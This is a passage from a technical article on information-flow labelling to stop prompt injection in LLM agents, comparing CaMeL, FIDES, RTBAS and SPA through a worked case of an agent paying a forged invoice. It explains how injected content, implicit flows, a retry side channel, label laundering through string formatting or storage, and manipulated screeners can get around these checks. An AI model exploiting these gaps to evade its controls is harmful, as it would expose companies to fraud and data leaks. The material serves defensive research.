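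A tool can return data that its arguments did not contain. A web search, for example, returns untrusted text even when the clerk typed the query. SPA therefore labels each tool result by joining the label of the call with a baseline label for the tool. Costa and colleagues also join the labels of any stored data the tool may have read.

In the last line of the example, `find_supplier` returns the company's own record, which may be accurate, but the invoice determined which record it returned. A forger who prints another supplier's name on the invoice causes the lookup to return that supplier's genuine account number. Under the propagation rule, the label therefore remains when a company replaces the account number on the invoice with the one in its ERP system, unless the clerk named the supplier in the request.

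The control-context label matters when uploaded data affects an action without appearing in it:

```
if d.amount < 20000:
    send_email(to="manager@company.example", body="Invoice received")
```

Both arguments come from the trusted plan. But the invoice's writer decided whether the email would go out, so pc is untrusted inside the branch, and so is the call. Loops work the same way. If the program sends one email per line of the invoice, the invoice's writer decides how many emails it sends.

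Planners do write programs in which a file's contents determine which tools the agent calls. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on a banking task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner could not know the instructions in advance, so it wrote a loop with a branch for each tool and used the file's contents to select the branch. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, an injected file exploited this twice, controlling the agent even though the planner had never read the file.

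### Why a model's output inherits its whole context

A program's code shows which variables each line reads, but nobody can yet inspect a large language model and reliably establish which passages in its context affected its answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so Costa and colleagues give a model's response the join of the labels on every message in its context and every tool description it received.

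Garby and colleagues follow the same rule in the LLMbda calculus, their small formal language for agents, and apply it to program code as well. If a model writes code after reading untrusted text, the code runs with an untrusted control-context label, so nothing it computes can be trusted. The fields of a record can carry separate labels, but converting the record to prompt text removes the boundaries between fields, so the text has to take the join of all the labels inside.

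As a result, everything soon carries the label. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term label creep for this. If the agent has read the invoice and the clerk then asks it to pay the office rent in the same conversation, the rent payment is labeled untrusted too, although it has nothing to do with the invoice.

Kenneth Biba described this behaviour in a 1970s report for the MITRE Corporation. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program's integrity falls to the level of the least trusted data it has read and does not rise again. The same rule applies to an agent with one label for its whole context. Timothy Fraser, who built the rule into Linux around 2000, used the term self-revocation for what happens when a program opens a file it is allowed to change, reads something untrusted and can no longer finish its changes. An agent asked to pay an invoice has the same problem,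 because reading the invoice removes its permission to pay.

The order of steps also matters. An agent can send a trusted email before it opens the PDF, but an email it sends afterwards is untrusted. Unnecessary reading can also lower the context's label. In one test by Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o fetched a list of Slack channels although the user had already named the channel, and the label stayed lower for the rest of the task.

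A context's label can safely become less restrictive only if the text that caused the restriction is removed. The LLMbda calculus has commands that let a program copy the conversation, have the model read the invoice in the copy, and then discard the copy. The main conversation keeps its trusted label because the invoice never entered it, but the answer returned from the copy is labeled untrusted. FIDES achieves much the same effect by keeping the text out of the planner's context.

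### FIDES with one label for the context

Costa and colleagues build FIDES in two stages, and the simpler stage shows what the second has to fix. In the basic loop, the software keeps one label for the whole conversation:

```
for each new message m:
    context_label = context_label ⊔ label(m)
    reply = model(conversation)           # gets context_label
    if reply is a tool call:
        check the policy, then run the call
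        label(result) = label(call) ⊔ labels of its arguments
                        ⊔ labels of the stored data it may read
```

The decision to call a tool and each argument in the call get the same label, because one model reply produced them all.

In the clerk's task, the call `read_file("invoice.pdf")` is trusted, but its result makes the context untrusted. The decision to call `send_payment` is therefore untrusted, and so are the account number and the amount. Even if the clerk had typed the amount in her request, it would still be untrusted here, because the model copied it out after reading the PDF, and instructions in the PDF could have made the model copy it wrongly.

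### FIDES with hidden variables

The full version of FIDES inserts a test before a tool result reaches the planner:

```
if label(result) is not ⊑ context_label:
    store the result and its label in a new variable
    show the planner only the variable's name
```

The planner therefore receives only results that would leave the context's label unchanged. The test also applies to individual fields in structured results, so if a tool returns an email with a trusted date and an untrusted body, the planner receives the date and a variable name in place of the body. FIDES differs from Willison's Dual LLM pattern mainly in deciding item by item what to hide, rather than hiding all untrusted content behind variables. When the planner uses a variable name in a tool call, the software replaces the name with the stored value and its original label.

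To get a particular field out of a hidden document, the planner calls the quarantined model through a tool named `query_llm`. The planner supplies a question, the variables to read and an output schema, which fixes the form of the answer. The answer goes into another variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of the variables that the model read. For the clerk's payment, the planner might issue these calls:

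```
read_file("invoice.pdf")                                  -> #read_file_0
query_llm("Which account?", #read_file_0, output=string)  -> #query_llm_0
query_llm("What total?",    #read_file_0, output=number)  -> #query_llm_1
send_payment(to=#query_llm_0, amount=#query_llm_1)
```

The labels on the payment now differ from those in the basic loop:

| Part of the payment call | Basic loop | With hidden variables |
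|---|---|---|
| The decision to call `send_payment` | Untrusted | Trusted |
| `to`, from the invoice | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| `amount`, from the invoice | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| `amount`, if the clerk had typed it | Untrusted | Trusted |

Hiding the invoice keeps the decision to pay and anything the clerk supplied trusted. The account number is untrusted in both designs because an outsider could have chosen it. This lets a policy treat a trusted decision with an untrusted recipient differently from a call that is untrusted throughout.

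The schema limits the form of the quarantined model's answer. Costa and colleagues propose enforcing it through constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing any token that would break the required format. A hidden instruction in the `note` field then can't make the model return a paragraph of text where the schema requires a number, though it can still make the model return the wrong number. The version of FIDES they tested left out constrained decoding, which most of their test tasks did not need, and created variables based only on integrity labels. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how much the schema contributes.

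The clerk might ask the agent to pay the invoice only if it is due this week. The planner then needs to see some of the data. It can reveal a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but the context takes on that variable's label, as in the basic loop. To limit what it reveals, the planner can first use `query_llm` to get a yes or no answer and inspect only that. FIDES records the answer's type in the label, so a policy can distinguish a yes or no from free text and may treat it as trusted.

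Hidden variables also make planning harder. In several tasks, GPT-4o confused variable names and passed the wrong variable to a tool. The labels were still correct, since each value keeps its label wherever it goes, but they don't prevent errors such as passing an invoice number as the amount.

### Estimating what influenced the model

Another way to reduce label creep is to estimate which parts of the context the model used. The software could then leave the invoice's label off the rent payment. RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System) takes this approach.

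Zhong and colleagues divide the conversation into regions, each with its own label. Before the model produces its next output, a component called a dependency screener selects the regions relevant to that output. The software joins the labels of those regions, then masks every region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The model receives only the masked conversation. If it generates a tool call that the joined label does not permit, the software prompts the user to confirm the call.

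One screener is a second language model that reads the marked regions and names the relevant ones. The other uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each piece of the input affects each piece of the output inside a model. Since the internals of commercial models are closed, the scores come from a small open model, and a small neural network uses them to decide whether each region is relevant. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

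In a separate benchmark on privacy leaks, Zhong and colleagues measured how often each method identified exactly which kinds of private data a tool call contained. The language-model judge was right for about 70% of calls and the attention method for about 57%. Assuming that every call contains every kind scored 56.7%, so the attention method was barely better than that on this measure. Both methods roughly doubled the agent's cost and running time on a set of banking tasks. They are still cheaper than an earlier method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which regenerates answers from different subsets of the context and, by Zhong and colleagues' count, needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of labels.

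Zhong and colleagues claim that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the software masks whatever the screener leaves out. This is mostly right. If the screener wrongly marks an invoice as irrelevant to its own payment, the software masks the invoice. The model then has no account number to pay, but no instruction hidden in the invoice reaches it either.

But the screener reads the whole conversation, including the attacker's text, and the label does not record that influence. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier unless one of today's uploaded letters cancels the order. One letter does cancel it, but a hidden sentence in the supplier's uploaded invoice causes the screener to mark every upload as irrelevant. The software masks them all, so the model never sees the cancellation, and the agent pays the supplier using details in the clerk's request. The decision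 to pay is labelled trusted, although a sentence in an upload caused it.

A system that followed the judge's advice to remove the label but left the text in the context would lose much more, because the attacker's instruction could then reach the model and produce a trusted tool call. Fixed propagation rules give a guarantee that holds for every possible upload. When a model or another heuristic decides what influenced what, the guarantee depends on those decisions being right, and an attacker can look for uploads that it gets wrong. For this reason, 81% accuracy on ordinary data is weak evidence of how the system would perform under attack.

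### Implicit flows

A program can also reveal a value without ever copying it. Suppose `limit` is the highest price that the purchasing department would accept. The supplier must not learn it. The simplest leak would send the supplier an email only if the limit is above 20,000 euros. CaMeL blocks this, because the condition reads a confidential value and the email runs under its label. This version takes a detour:

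```
high = limit > 20000        # confidential
a = True                    # public
b = True                    # public
if high: a = False
if a:    b = False
if b:    send_email(to=supplier, body="Thank you")
```

Suppose the software updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to it.

| Line | Limit above 20,000 | Limit of 20,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| `if high: a = False` | Runs; `a` is False and confidential | Skipped; `a` stays True and public |
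| `if a: b = False` | Skipped; `b` stays True and public | Runs; `b` is False and public |
| `if b: send_email(...)` | The supplier gets an email | No email |

In both cases `b` ends up labeled public, so the software does not stop the email. Yet the supplier can tell whether the limit is above 20,000 euros by whether the email arrives. When the limit is high, the line that would have set `b` to False does not run, and software that tracks only the lines that run cannot label `b` because of it. Information flows through a program's decisions rather than its data are called implicit flows. Garby and colleagues trace the trick to a 1974 paper by J. S. Fenton.

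The same program can also break integrity. If the first line tests whether the `note` field contains the word "urgent" and the last line makes a payment, whoever wrote the invoice decides whether the company pays, but the software records that decision as trusted.

One remedy is to stop the program when it tries to change a public variable under a confidential control-context label. The program above would then halt at `a = False` if the limit is high. The supplier would get no email in either case. The LLMbda calculus takes this approach and extends it to conversations, which can leak in the same way as variables. In Garby and colleagues' example, a program tells a model that x is false, corrects this to true only if a secret is true, then asks the model for x. Their interpreter blocks the correction.

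SPA instead examines the program before it runs, checking both branches of every condition under that condition's label. Its planning language also prevents the trick, because a plan can set each variable only once and loses anything set inside a branch when the branch ends.

### Three gaps in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues used a version of this program to show that CaMeL misses untaken branches. They also found two other ways its labels can fail.

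CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, but it runs inside an ordinary Python loop that does not. If a program fails, the loop gets another from the planner and starts again with clean labels. A program can exploit this by attempting a forbidden call only if the first binary digit of a secret is 1. The interpreter blocks the call, but the loop still detects the failure, and the next program can test the second digit. At one digit per attempt, 16 attempts are enough for any whole number up to 65,535. CaMeL's developers knew about this channel and censor the error messages that pass through it, which narrows the channel but gives no formal guarantee.

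Closing this gap makes it harder for an agent to recover from mistakes. If the retry loop tracks labels, as it does in the LLMbda calculus, a failed attempt that has read untrusted data makes every later attempt untrusted. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, therefore tests its program on an artificial copy of the bank account and files, which it can safely trust, and runs only the finished program on the real ones. SPA avoids the problem by calling the planner once per request and never giving it the reason a plan failed, so the planner cannot correct even a small mistake.

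The third gap is the simplest. In CaMeL, inserting an untrusted value into a string literal makes it trusted, which Garby and colleagues mention only in a footnote. For the clerk's payment, two lines that do the same thing would carry different labels:

```
send_payment(to=d.bank_account, amount=d.amount)        # recipient untrusted
send_payment(to=f"{d.bank_account}", amount=d.amount)   # recipient trusted
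```

The third gap is probably the most serious for an upload label. The first two need a fairly contrived program, and an outsider has little chance to shape the program because CaMeL's planner writes it before anyone opens the invoice. But planners routinely insert values into strings, so a thief would only need to have an account number on the invoice. The third gap is also the easiest to fix, since the interpreter only has to apply its rule for string building to this form too. Fixing the gap for untaken branches would require changing how CaMeL tracks labels or the language in which it writes its plans.

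### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Even when label tracking works as intended, FIDES and the LLMbda calculus provide different guarantees about implicit flows.

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy. This means that, for any sequence of tool calls the agent makes, outsiders would see exactly the same effects if the confidential data were different and the agent repeated the same sequence. The agent therefore does not copy any part of a confidential value to a place where outsiders can read it. The guarantee does not cover which sequence of calls the agent chooses. An agent that emails the supplier only when the limit is high still satisfies explicit secrecy, because the email itself contains nothing confidential.

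Noninterference is stricter. Changing the confidential data must not change anything outsiders can see, including which calls the agent makes. The email to the supplier breaks this rule. For integrity, the rule is that changing the uploaded invoice must not change anything labelled trusted.

Costa and colleagues considered noninterference and rejected it as too restrictive. In their analysis, it would in effect forbid the agent to use any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read confidential data. They point out that TaintDroid, a well-known system for tracking private data on Android phones, made the same choice. Garby and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is weakest in agents that write and run their own code, where data can easily become control and a program can leak through its decisions quickly. (Their introduction credits FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but their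 later discussion, like FIDES's own paper, describes explicit secrecy.)

The LLMbda calculus does guarantee noninterference, except that a secret may determine whether a run stops or continues. This exception allows the program with `a = False` to halt. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the noninterference theorem compares the probabilities of different outcomes. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and the interpreter they verified is the one that calls the model. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running.

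The theorem still depends on correct initial labels. It also treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas a real agent works with outside systems such as a bank and an ERP database. Explicitly endorsing a value removes the protection for that value, as intended.

### Saved files and databases

A value that the agent stores can come back without its label, like the file on the shared drive. Within a conversation, FIDES keeps the context's label from one turn to the next. If the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, the summary needs the old label too, because a model wrote it after reading the untrusted text. A new conversation can start with a clean label as long as nothing from the old one is carried into it.

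Files and databases need their own labels. In FIDES's formal model, a tool that writes to storage also updates the label of whatever it may have changed. The new label is the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the stored data that the tool may have read. When the agent creates the ERP record for the invoice, the record is labeled untrusted, and any agent that reads it next month gets an account number labeled untrusted.

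How well this works depends on how finely the database stores labels. If the whole supplier table has a single label, one invoice makes every supplier's record untrusted. Old untrusted rows can also be marked as trusted by mistake. When the clerk adds a supplier by hand, the tool's result is trusted, and a careless implementation would apply that label to the whole table. To prevent this, the software must treat adding a row as if the tool had read the table first.

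Most business software has nowhere to store such a label. Zhong and colleagues describe the consequence with two messaging tools, one that may send private data and one that returns sent messages as public data. An agent that sends a private message to its own user and then reads it back has laundered the message, meaning that it has removed the label without anyone deciding to trust the value. In the clerk's case, the ERP system could act as both tools. The agent saves the thief's account number in a supplier record in October, and in November another agent looks up the supplier and receives the number as trusted company data. This is worse than losing the label in a single conversation, because companies check new invoices against supplier records.

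### Carrying labels between requests

Agents that remember earlier work face the same problem. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch a company's invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number can now redirect the payment, and if the planner reads what the agent saved, it could follow the hidden instruction even if the agent ignored it on Monday.

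SPA splits each saved result into three parts:

| Part | Monday's invoice details | Who uses it on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The account number and amount | The program that carries out the plan |
| Label | Untrusted | The checker that examines the plan |
| Description | "Payment details from the Acme invoice", with the names and types of the fields | The planner |

The planner can safely read the description because Monday's planner wrote it before any tool opened the invoice. If a model wrote the description after reading the invoice, even a short description would pass untrusted text to the next planner.

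On Tuesday, the planner identifies the saved details by their description and writes a plan that retrieves them and pays the account. Retrieval is a separate kind of step in SPA's planning language, and it restores the label from Monday. The checker then applies the single-step formula to each step of the plan. The user's request is trusted, so pc is trusted, but the untrusted account number makes the payment step untrusted. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects the whole plan before any tool runs.

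SPA is coarser than FIDES in that it compares the joined label of all the inputs with a single requirement for the tool. It therefore cannot require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. Girrens and Wang list separate requirements for each argument and labels for individual fields as future work.

The persistence test used the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for attacks on agents, split into conversations of two to five requests. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the right saved result in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had stored one. The figure falls to 73.4% if cases where nothing was stored count as failures. The planner can therefore usually find saved values again even though they are hidden from it.

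The test provides much less evidence about security. With the label checks off, Girrens and Wang also let later planners read the saved values directly, which SPA is meant to prevent, and the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They acknowledge that their attack mainly targets tool results within a request and barely tests instructions that lie dormant until a later one. The case for SPA's handling of Monday's invoice therefore rests on the system's design, and no one has yet tested it with attacks designed to use such delayed instructions.

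## Which actions are irreversible and what the blocking rule checks

When the agent requests a payment, the software knows the label of each argument and of the decision to pay. Under the rule that Tallam and Miller propose, whether the call may run depends on whether the action is irreversible. They don't define "irreversible", and one of their examples, modifying ERP systems, is doubtful because accounting software can usually reverse a posting.

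### Irreversible, consequential, visible and privileged

An action is irreversible if the agent's operator, here the clerk's company, cannot fully undo its effect. Three other terms for risky actions overlap in meaning with "irreversible".

Costa and colleagues call an action consequential if its effects matter enough that only trusted data should cause it. The term covers some changes that a company can undo, such as lifting a payment block on a supplier. An externally visible action is one that somebody outside the company can observe. A web search is externally visible because it may show up in a site's visitor statistics, but it leaves nothing to undo. Deleting the only copy of a contract is irreversible, though nobody outside can see it. A privileged action needs a permission that most users lack, but some privileged actions, such as reading the payroll, change nothing.

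Confusing these terms makes the rule block the wrong calls. If the rule covers every externally visible action, the agent can't search the web once it has read the invoice. If it covers only privileged actions, the agent can send any email, since every employee has permission to send email.

Six actions from an accounts department show how the definition works in practice.

| Action | Can the company undo it alone? | Irreversible? |
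|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft email | Yes, by deleting the draft | No |
| Sending an email to the supplier | No, the supplier has a copy | Yes |
| Posting a journal entry | Usually, with an opposite entry | Depends on later events |
| Changing a supplier's bank account | The record yes, payments already made no | Depends on whether anyone has paid |
| Settling a payment | No, the money is in someone else's account | Yes |
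| Deleting a record | Only if the system kept a copy | Depends on the system |

The company can send a correction after a wrong email, but it can't take back what the supplier has read. Outlook's recall function works only for recipients in the same organisation. A deleted record may still be in a recycle bin or a backup, but restoring a whole database from a backup can erase other people's later changes.

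### What accounting software can reverse

Microsoft's *Reverse journal postings and undo receipts/shipments* gives the rules for reversing entries in Business Central, the company's ERP system for smaller businesses. The software keeps the original entry and cancels it with a second one that has the same document number and posting date but the opposite sign. A user can reverse an entry only once, and only if it came from a general journal. An invoice posted through purchasing documents needs another kind of correction, such as a credit memo. According to Microsoft's *Correct journal entries*, a supplier entry must also be unapplied, meaning that nobody has matched it to a payment.

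SAP's documentation for an older release of its accounting software describes similar limits. A user can't reverse a document that contains cleared items, such as an invoice matched to its payment, without first resetting the clearing. Documents from the purchasing component need that component's reversal function, because the accounting function doesn't reverse all the values. If the accounting period has closed, the reversal goes into an open one, so the earlier period's figures keep the error. The South Carolina Comptroller General advises SAP users to prefer the built-in reversal function to a manual offsetting entry, because the function links the two documents and leaves a clear audit trail.

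In the clerk's task, the payment therefore changes whether the ERP entry is reversible. Before the payment, another posting can cancel the entry. Once someone has matched the payment to the entry, the company must undo the match before it can cancel the entry. A developer who permanently marks the tool `create_erp_record` as reversible or irreversible will be wrong part of the time.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on when the company notices the error. A forged invoice may go unnoticed for weeks, until the real supplier complains that nobody has paid. By then the accounts department may have matched the entry to the payment and closed the month. It is safer to classify an action by whether the company could still undo it on the day it is likely to discover the mistake. By that test, a posted invoice can be irreversible even though the software has a button to reverse it.

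Changing the bank account in the supplier's record causes a similar problem. Anyone with the right permission can change it back in seconds, but every payment made in between has gone to the wrong account.

### Why a settled payment is hard to recover

Article 80 of *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) bars payers from revoking a payment order once their bank has received it. If the payer and the bank have agreed on a later date for the payment, the payer can revoke the order until the end of the business day before that date. After the deadline, the payer can revoke it only if the bank agrees.

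Once the money has arrived, the company's bank can ask for it back. For ordinary euro transfers, the European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT R-transactions* (2024) lists the possible replies. The payee's bank has to answer within 15 banking business days, but it may answer that the payee refuses, that the payee hasn't responded, that the account is closed or that the account holds too little money. After most of these refusals, the payer's next step under the guidance is to contact the payee directly, which is unlikely to recover money from a thief.

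### Drafts, holding periods and staged postings

A company can split some irreversible actions into two steps. The agent performs the first step, which the company can undo, and the second step, the release, makes the effect permanent. For an email, the first step is a draft or a message that the mail server holds for a few minutes. For a payment, it is an order dated several days ahead, which the company can still revoke under Article 80. For an accounting entry, it is an unposted journal line.

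Databases can offer the same protection for whole sets of changes. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes branches, which are isolated copies of the data where an agent can try changes. If the changes would damage the live database, the software discards the copy.

Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow* describes how a business can require approval for the most dangerous change in the clerk's task, an edit to a supplier's bank account. In Microsoft's finance software for larger businesses, an administrator can choose which fields of the account require approval to change. When someone edits one of these fields, the old value stays in use until an approver accepts the new one.

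An agent could bypass this control by writing through the import interface instead of the web pages that employees use, because imports have their own setting. That setting can let imports change every field without approval, reject any import that would change a protected field, or turn such changes into proposals that someone still has to submit for approval. If a company protects its web pages but lets imports change every field, its agent can still change the supplier's account number without approval.

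Splitting an action into a draft and a release helps only if a person or program checks it before the release, using information from outside the invoice. Without that check, a two-day hold on a payment to a thief's account only delays the theft. The draft must also keep its labels, and the blocking rule must apply to the release. If the software checks only the creation of the draft, the agent can save the thief's account number in an unposted entry, which the rule allows, and a routine job can post the entry overnight.

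### The rule for integrity and for confidentiality

Costa and colleagues define two policies that FIDES can check before each tool call. With a1 to an as the labels of the arguments, they are:

```
trusted action:   decision ⊔ a1 ⊔ ... ⊔ an = trusted
permitted flow:   R ⊆ readers(a), for each argument a that sends data out
```

The trusted-action policy blocks a call if any of its arguments is untrusted or if the decision to make the call is untrusted. The permitted-flow policy requires everyone in R, the set of people who will receive the data, to be in readers(a), the set of people allowed to read it. If the confirmation email goes to the supplier and to a consultant who isn't allowed to see prices, the software blocks the whole email.

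The upload rule adds a test for irreversibility and a way out through an exception grant:

```
block the call if
    the action is irreversible, and
    no exception grant covers the call, and
    either  decision ⊔ a1 ⊔ ... ⊔ an = untrusted       # integrity
    or      R ⊄ readers(a) for some a that it sends    # confidentiality
```

Tallam and Miller mention only data flowing into an action, which would cover the action's arguments but not the agent's decision to act. If the agent has read the invoice itself, a hidden sentence could persuade it to pay a genuine supplier a second time, using an account number and amount from the company's records. None of those arguments carries the upload label, so a rule that checks only arguments would allow the payment.

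The two conditions also protect against different risks. If a company enforces only the trusted-action policy, its agent may still send confidential data to people who aren't cleared to read it, but only when trusted data led to the decision. Costa and colleagues relate this to a property called robust declassification and suggest that such disclosures can be assumed intentional. That assumption is generous, because they also point out that models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trustworthy.

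*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts either of two policies for tools that send data out. The agent may send an email if a trusted decision led to it or if every recipient is allowed to read it. This stops an injected instruction from leaking secrets, but not from making the agent send the supplier a false message that contains nothing secret. The upload rule requires an email to pass both tests because it is meant to prevent irreversible mistakes as well as leaks.

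### Separate limits for each argument

A rule on the whole call treats every argument alike. Suppose the clerk names the supplier in her request, and the agent takes the supplier's email address from the ERP system. Only the amount in the text of the confirmation email comes from an uploaded file. The trusted-action policy, applied to the whole call, still blocks the email because the join of all the labels is untrusted.

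Kolluri and colleagues give the decision and each argument a limit of its own. A call passes if no label is more restrictive than its limit:

```
decision ⊑ limit(decision)   and   ai ⊑ limit(ai) for every argument
```

The whole-call rule sets every limit to "trusted". For email, a company can instead require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, but accept an untrusted body, as in the messaging rule that Costa and colleagues suggest. The confirmation then goes out under this rule.

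The looser limit lets the email body contain any text from the upload. A forger can therefore write a sentence such as "please send our next order to the new warehouse", and the agent may send it to the real supplier from the company's real address. If the uploaded part of the body is restricted to a number, the forger can still get the wrong amount into the email, but not a new instruction.

Strict limits belong on the arguments that determine who benefits from an action and by how much. For a payment, these are the account number and the amount. The amount needs a strict limit too because a dishonest supplier could inflate the total without changing the account number. The limit on the reference line that appears on the bank statement can be looser. In the ERP record, the account number needs a strict limit, but the delivery remark does not, as long as the database stores the remark with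 its label.

### The rule applied to the invoice

In the pseudocode below, `U(x)` is true if `x` carries the upload label, and `pc` is again the control-context label. An exception grant would override a `BLOCK`.

```
check_payment(to, amount):
    if U(pc) or U(to) or U(amount):    return BLOCK
    return ALLOW

check_erp_record(supplier, amount, account, status):
    if U(pc):                          return BLOCK
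    if status == "draft":              return ALLOW   # keep the labels
    if U(supplier) or U(amount) or U(account):

return BLOCK
    return ALLOW

check_email(to, body):
    if U(pc) or U(to):                 return BLOCK
    if to not in readers(body):        return BLOCK
    return ALLOW
```

The planner's original program copies every value from the invoice. A safer program would take the account number and email address from the ERP system and the amount from the purchase order.

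| Call | Values copied from the invoice | Values taken from company records |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Block: the account and amount carry the label | Allow |
| ERP record, as a draft | Allow | Allow |
| ERP record, posted | Block: all three values carry the label | Allow |
| Email | Block: the invoice supplied the recipient | Allow, even with the invoice's amount in the body, because the supplier may read its own price |

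The method in the right-hand column works only if the clerk names the supplier and the purchase order in her request and the company's records are correct. If the agent instead looks them up by the name printed on the invoice, the results inherit the upload label.

A sensible program would compare the invoice with those records and pay only if they agree. But that comparison makes the decision depend on the invoice, so `pc` becomes untrusted and the rule blocks the payment. A policy can avoid this by trusting yes-or-no answers, as FIDES allows, because they carry at most one bit from the upload. The exception is fairly safe here because the clerk has already ordered the payment and the company's records fix the account and the amount, so a forger can influence only whether the payment goes ahead. If the agent asked the quarantined model "should we pay this invoice?" without such limits, a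 forger who controlled the answer could cost the company 18,400 euros.

### The argument for blocking

The case for the rule rests on four claims:

1. Text in an uploaded file can steer a model.
2. No detector or model is reliable enough at recognising such text.
3. Some of the resulting harm is beyond repair.
4. Ordinary code should therefore check where the data came from before an irreversible action.

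In CaMeL, the planner never reads the file, but the quarantined model does and can return a false value. An attacker can also influence an agent without giving it an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes judgement manipulation, in which slanted content changes an agent's conclusion. In its example, a submitted paper praises itself as the best work in its field, and a reviewing agent rates it too highly. The paper proposes requiring an agent to reach the same decision with and without any text that is irrelevant to the task. An invoice that describes itself as overdue and already approved could sway an agent in the same way.

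The blocking rule only partly solves this problem. It can stop a payment based on a biased judgement, but the agent can still tell the clerk that the invoice looks fine. If the clerk then orders the payment, the decision counts as trusted.

The claim about detectors has become harder to defend as models have improved, but whether a failure rate is low enough depends on the number of attempts and the size of the loss. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted nearly all single attempts in the Anthropic benchmark described earlier, which a company might reasonably accept because its clerks probably do no better. However, attackers' success rate reached 5–6% after 100 attempts. With 18,400 euros at stake, a persistent attacker would cost the company about 1,000 euros on average.

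Benchmark figures also describe particular attacks. PromptArmor's attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a high success rate with the same model. Kolluri and colleagues cite two 2025 studies for the view that model training, defensive prompts and classifiers give no strong guarantee and remain vulnerable to sophisticated injections. Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two detectors. One prompts an existing model to find and remove injected text, and the other uses a small model trained for the purpose. Neither is guaranteed to stop attacks that its developers didn't anticipate.

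The comparison with clerks supports the rule. Companies require a second person to approve a new bank account, however experienced the clerk is, rather than relying on the clerk to spot a forged invoice. Better injection detectors wouldn't remove the need for this control, since they can't recognise a false account number.

Irreversibility is only a rough guide to which calls deserve a check. Some irreversible actions hardly matter, such as sending a misspelt thank-you note, while a reversible one can do great damage before anyone notices it. A stolen payment is irreversible but not catastrophic, because a company can insure itself against fraud or absorb the loss. Leaked information does more lasting harm, because neither insurance nor a refund makes it secret again. A company could reasonably exempt small payments if it also limits their total, since an attacker can split a large theft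 into many small ones. Such a limit would require the policy to take past actions into account, and Costa and colleagues note that their policies can be extended to do this.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the other claims, because a company could ignore labels and ask a person to approve every irreversible action. Many agents work roughly like this. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code makes read-only tool calls on its own and asks the user to approve the others. Labels let the software skip the approval request when it can show that a call complies with the policy, so on this view a company tracks origin partly to avoid asking its clerks about every payment.

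Another alternative is to check the value itself. If the account number on the invoice matches the one on file, its origin matters little. This is probably the better test for fields with a known right answer, and a company can combine it with provenance labels by removing the upload label from a value that matches. It doesn't work for a new supplier or for free text, where there is nothing to compare.

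A small test by DAPLab offers no support for using a second model, instead of code, to check data flows and enforce the upload rule. Two leading models received a tax rule that lets a business deduct only half the cost of a meal, along with a database query and its results, and had to decide whether the query broke the rule. Half of the ten queries in each setting did. Accuracy never exceeded 50% in any setting, which is what random guessing would achieve, and GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus only by rejecting every query. The test covers a single rule, and DAPLab ran it to promote its own alternative. It also measures policy checking, not how well models detect injections.

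A check written in code can also fail, because it assumes that the payment tool works as described. A malicious add-on could pass the label check and then send the money elsewhere. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 third-party agent skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do, that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. They credit CaMeL with full protection of instructions and data flows but none against biased judgement or deceptive tools. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's code, so the credit for data flows applies more to its design than to its implementation.

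### Green, yellow and red tiers

Tallam and Miller object that CaMeL treats all untrusted inputs as equally risky. Under their three risk tiers, the strength of the check depends on the action.

| Tier | Actions | Check | In the clerk's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Reading public data or internal data marked as open | Basic provenance check | Looking up a public company register |
| Yellow | Changes within the user's own environment | Light confirmation if any argument is untrusted | Saving a draft ERP entry |
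| Red | Irreversible or externally visible operations | Full capability checks and multi-factor approval | Paying the supplier, sending the email |

The tiers are easy to explain to an accounts department and would reserve the strongest checks for the actions that need them, but their boundaries need work. No tier covers reading the invoice, which is neither public nor open. The yellow tier's example is moving a file to a shared folder, but this can expose the file to people who had no access before. If the file is a confidential contract, the company can't undo the leak. The red tier's examples include privileged interfaces, so it combines three of the properties distinguished above.

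As written, the red tier also requires multi-factor approval for every external email, even if the email contains nothing from an upload. The label would then not reduce the clerk's work on the actions that need approval most often. Tallam and Miller warn that people who see too many prompts approve them without reading them. A better version would require approval in the red tier only when a label breaks the policy, as the yellow tier already does.

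Tallam and Miller cite a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as evidence that such tiers keep most legitimate work running. The guide defines attribute-based access control, which grants access based on properties of the user, the data and the situation, but it does not evaluate these tiers. Nobody appears to have measured how they would perform.

### Block, ask or allow in Microsoft's Agent Framework

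The version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework is experimental and so far works only in Python. A developer declares what each tool accepts, and the framework compares the declaration with the current labels before the tool runs:

```
@tool(additional_properties={"accepts_untrusted": False})
async def send_payment(to, amount): ...

@tool(additional_properties={"max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
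async def post_comment(text): ...
```

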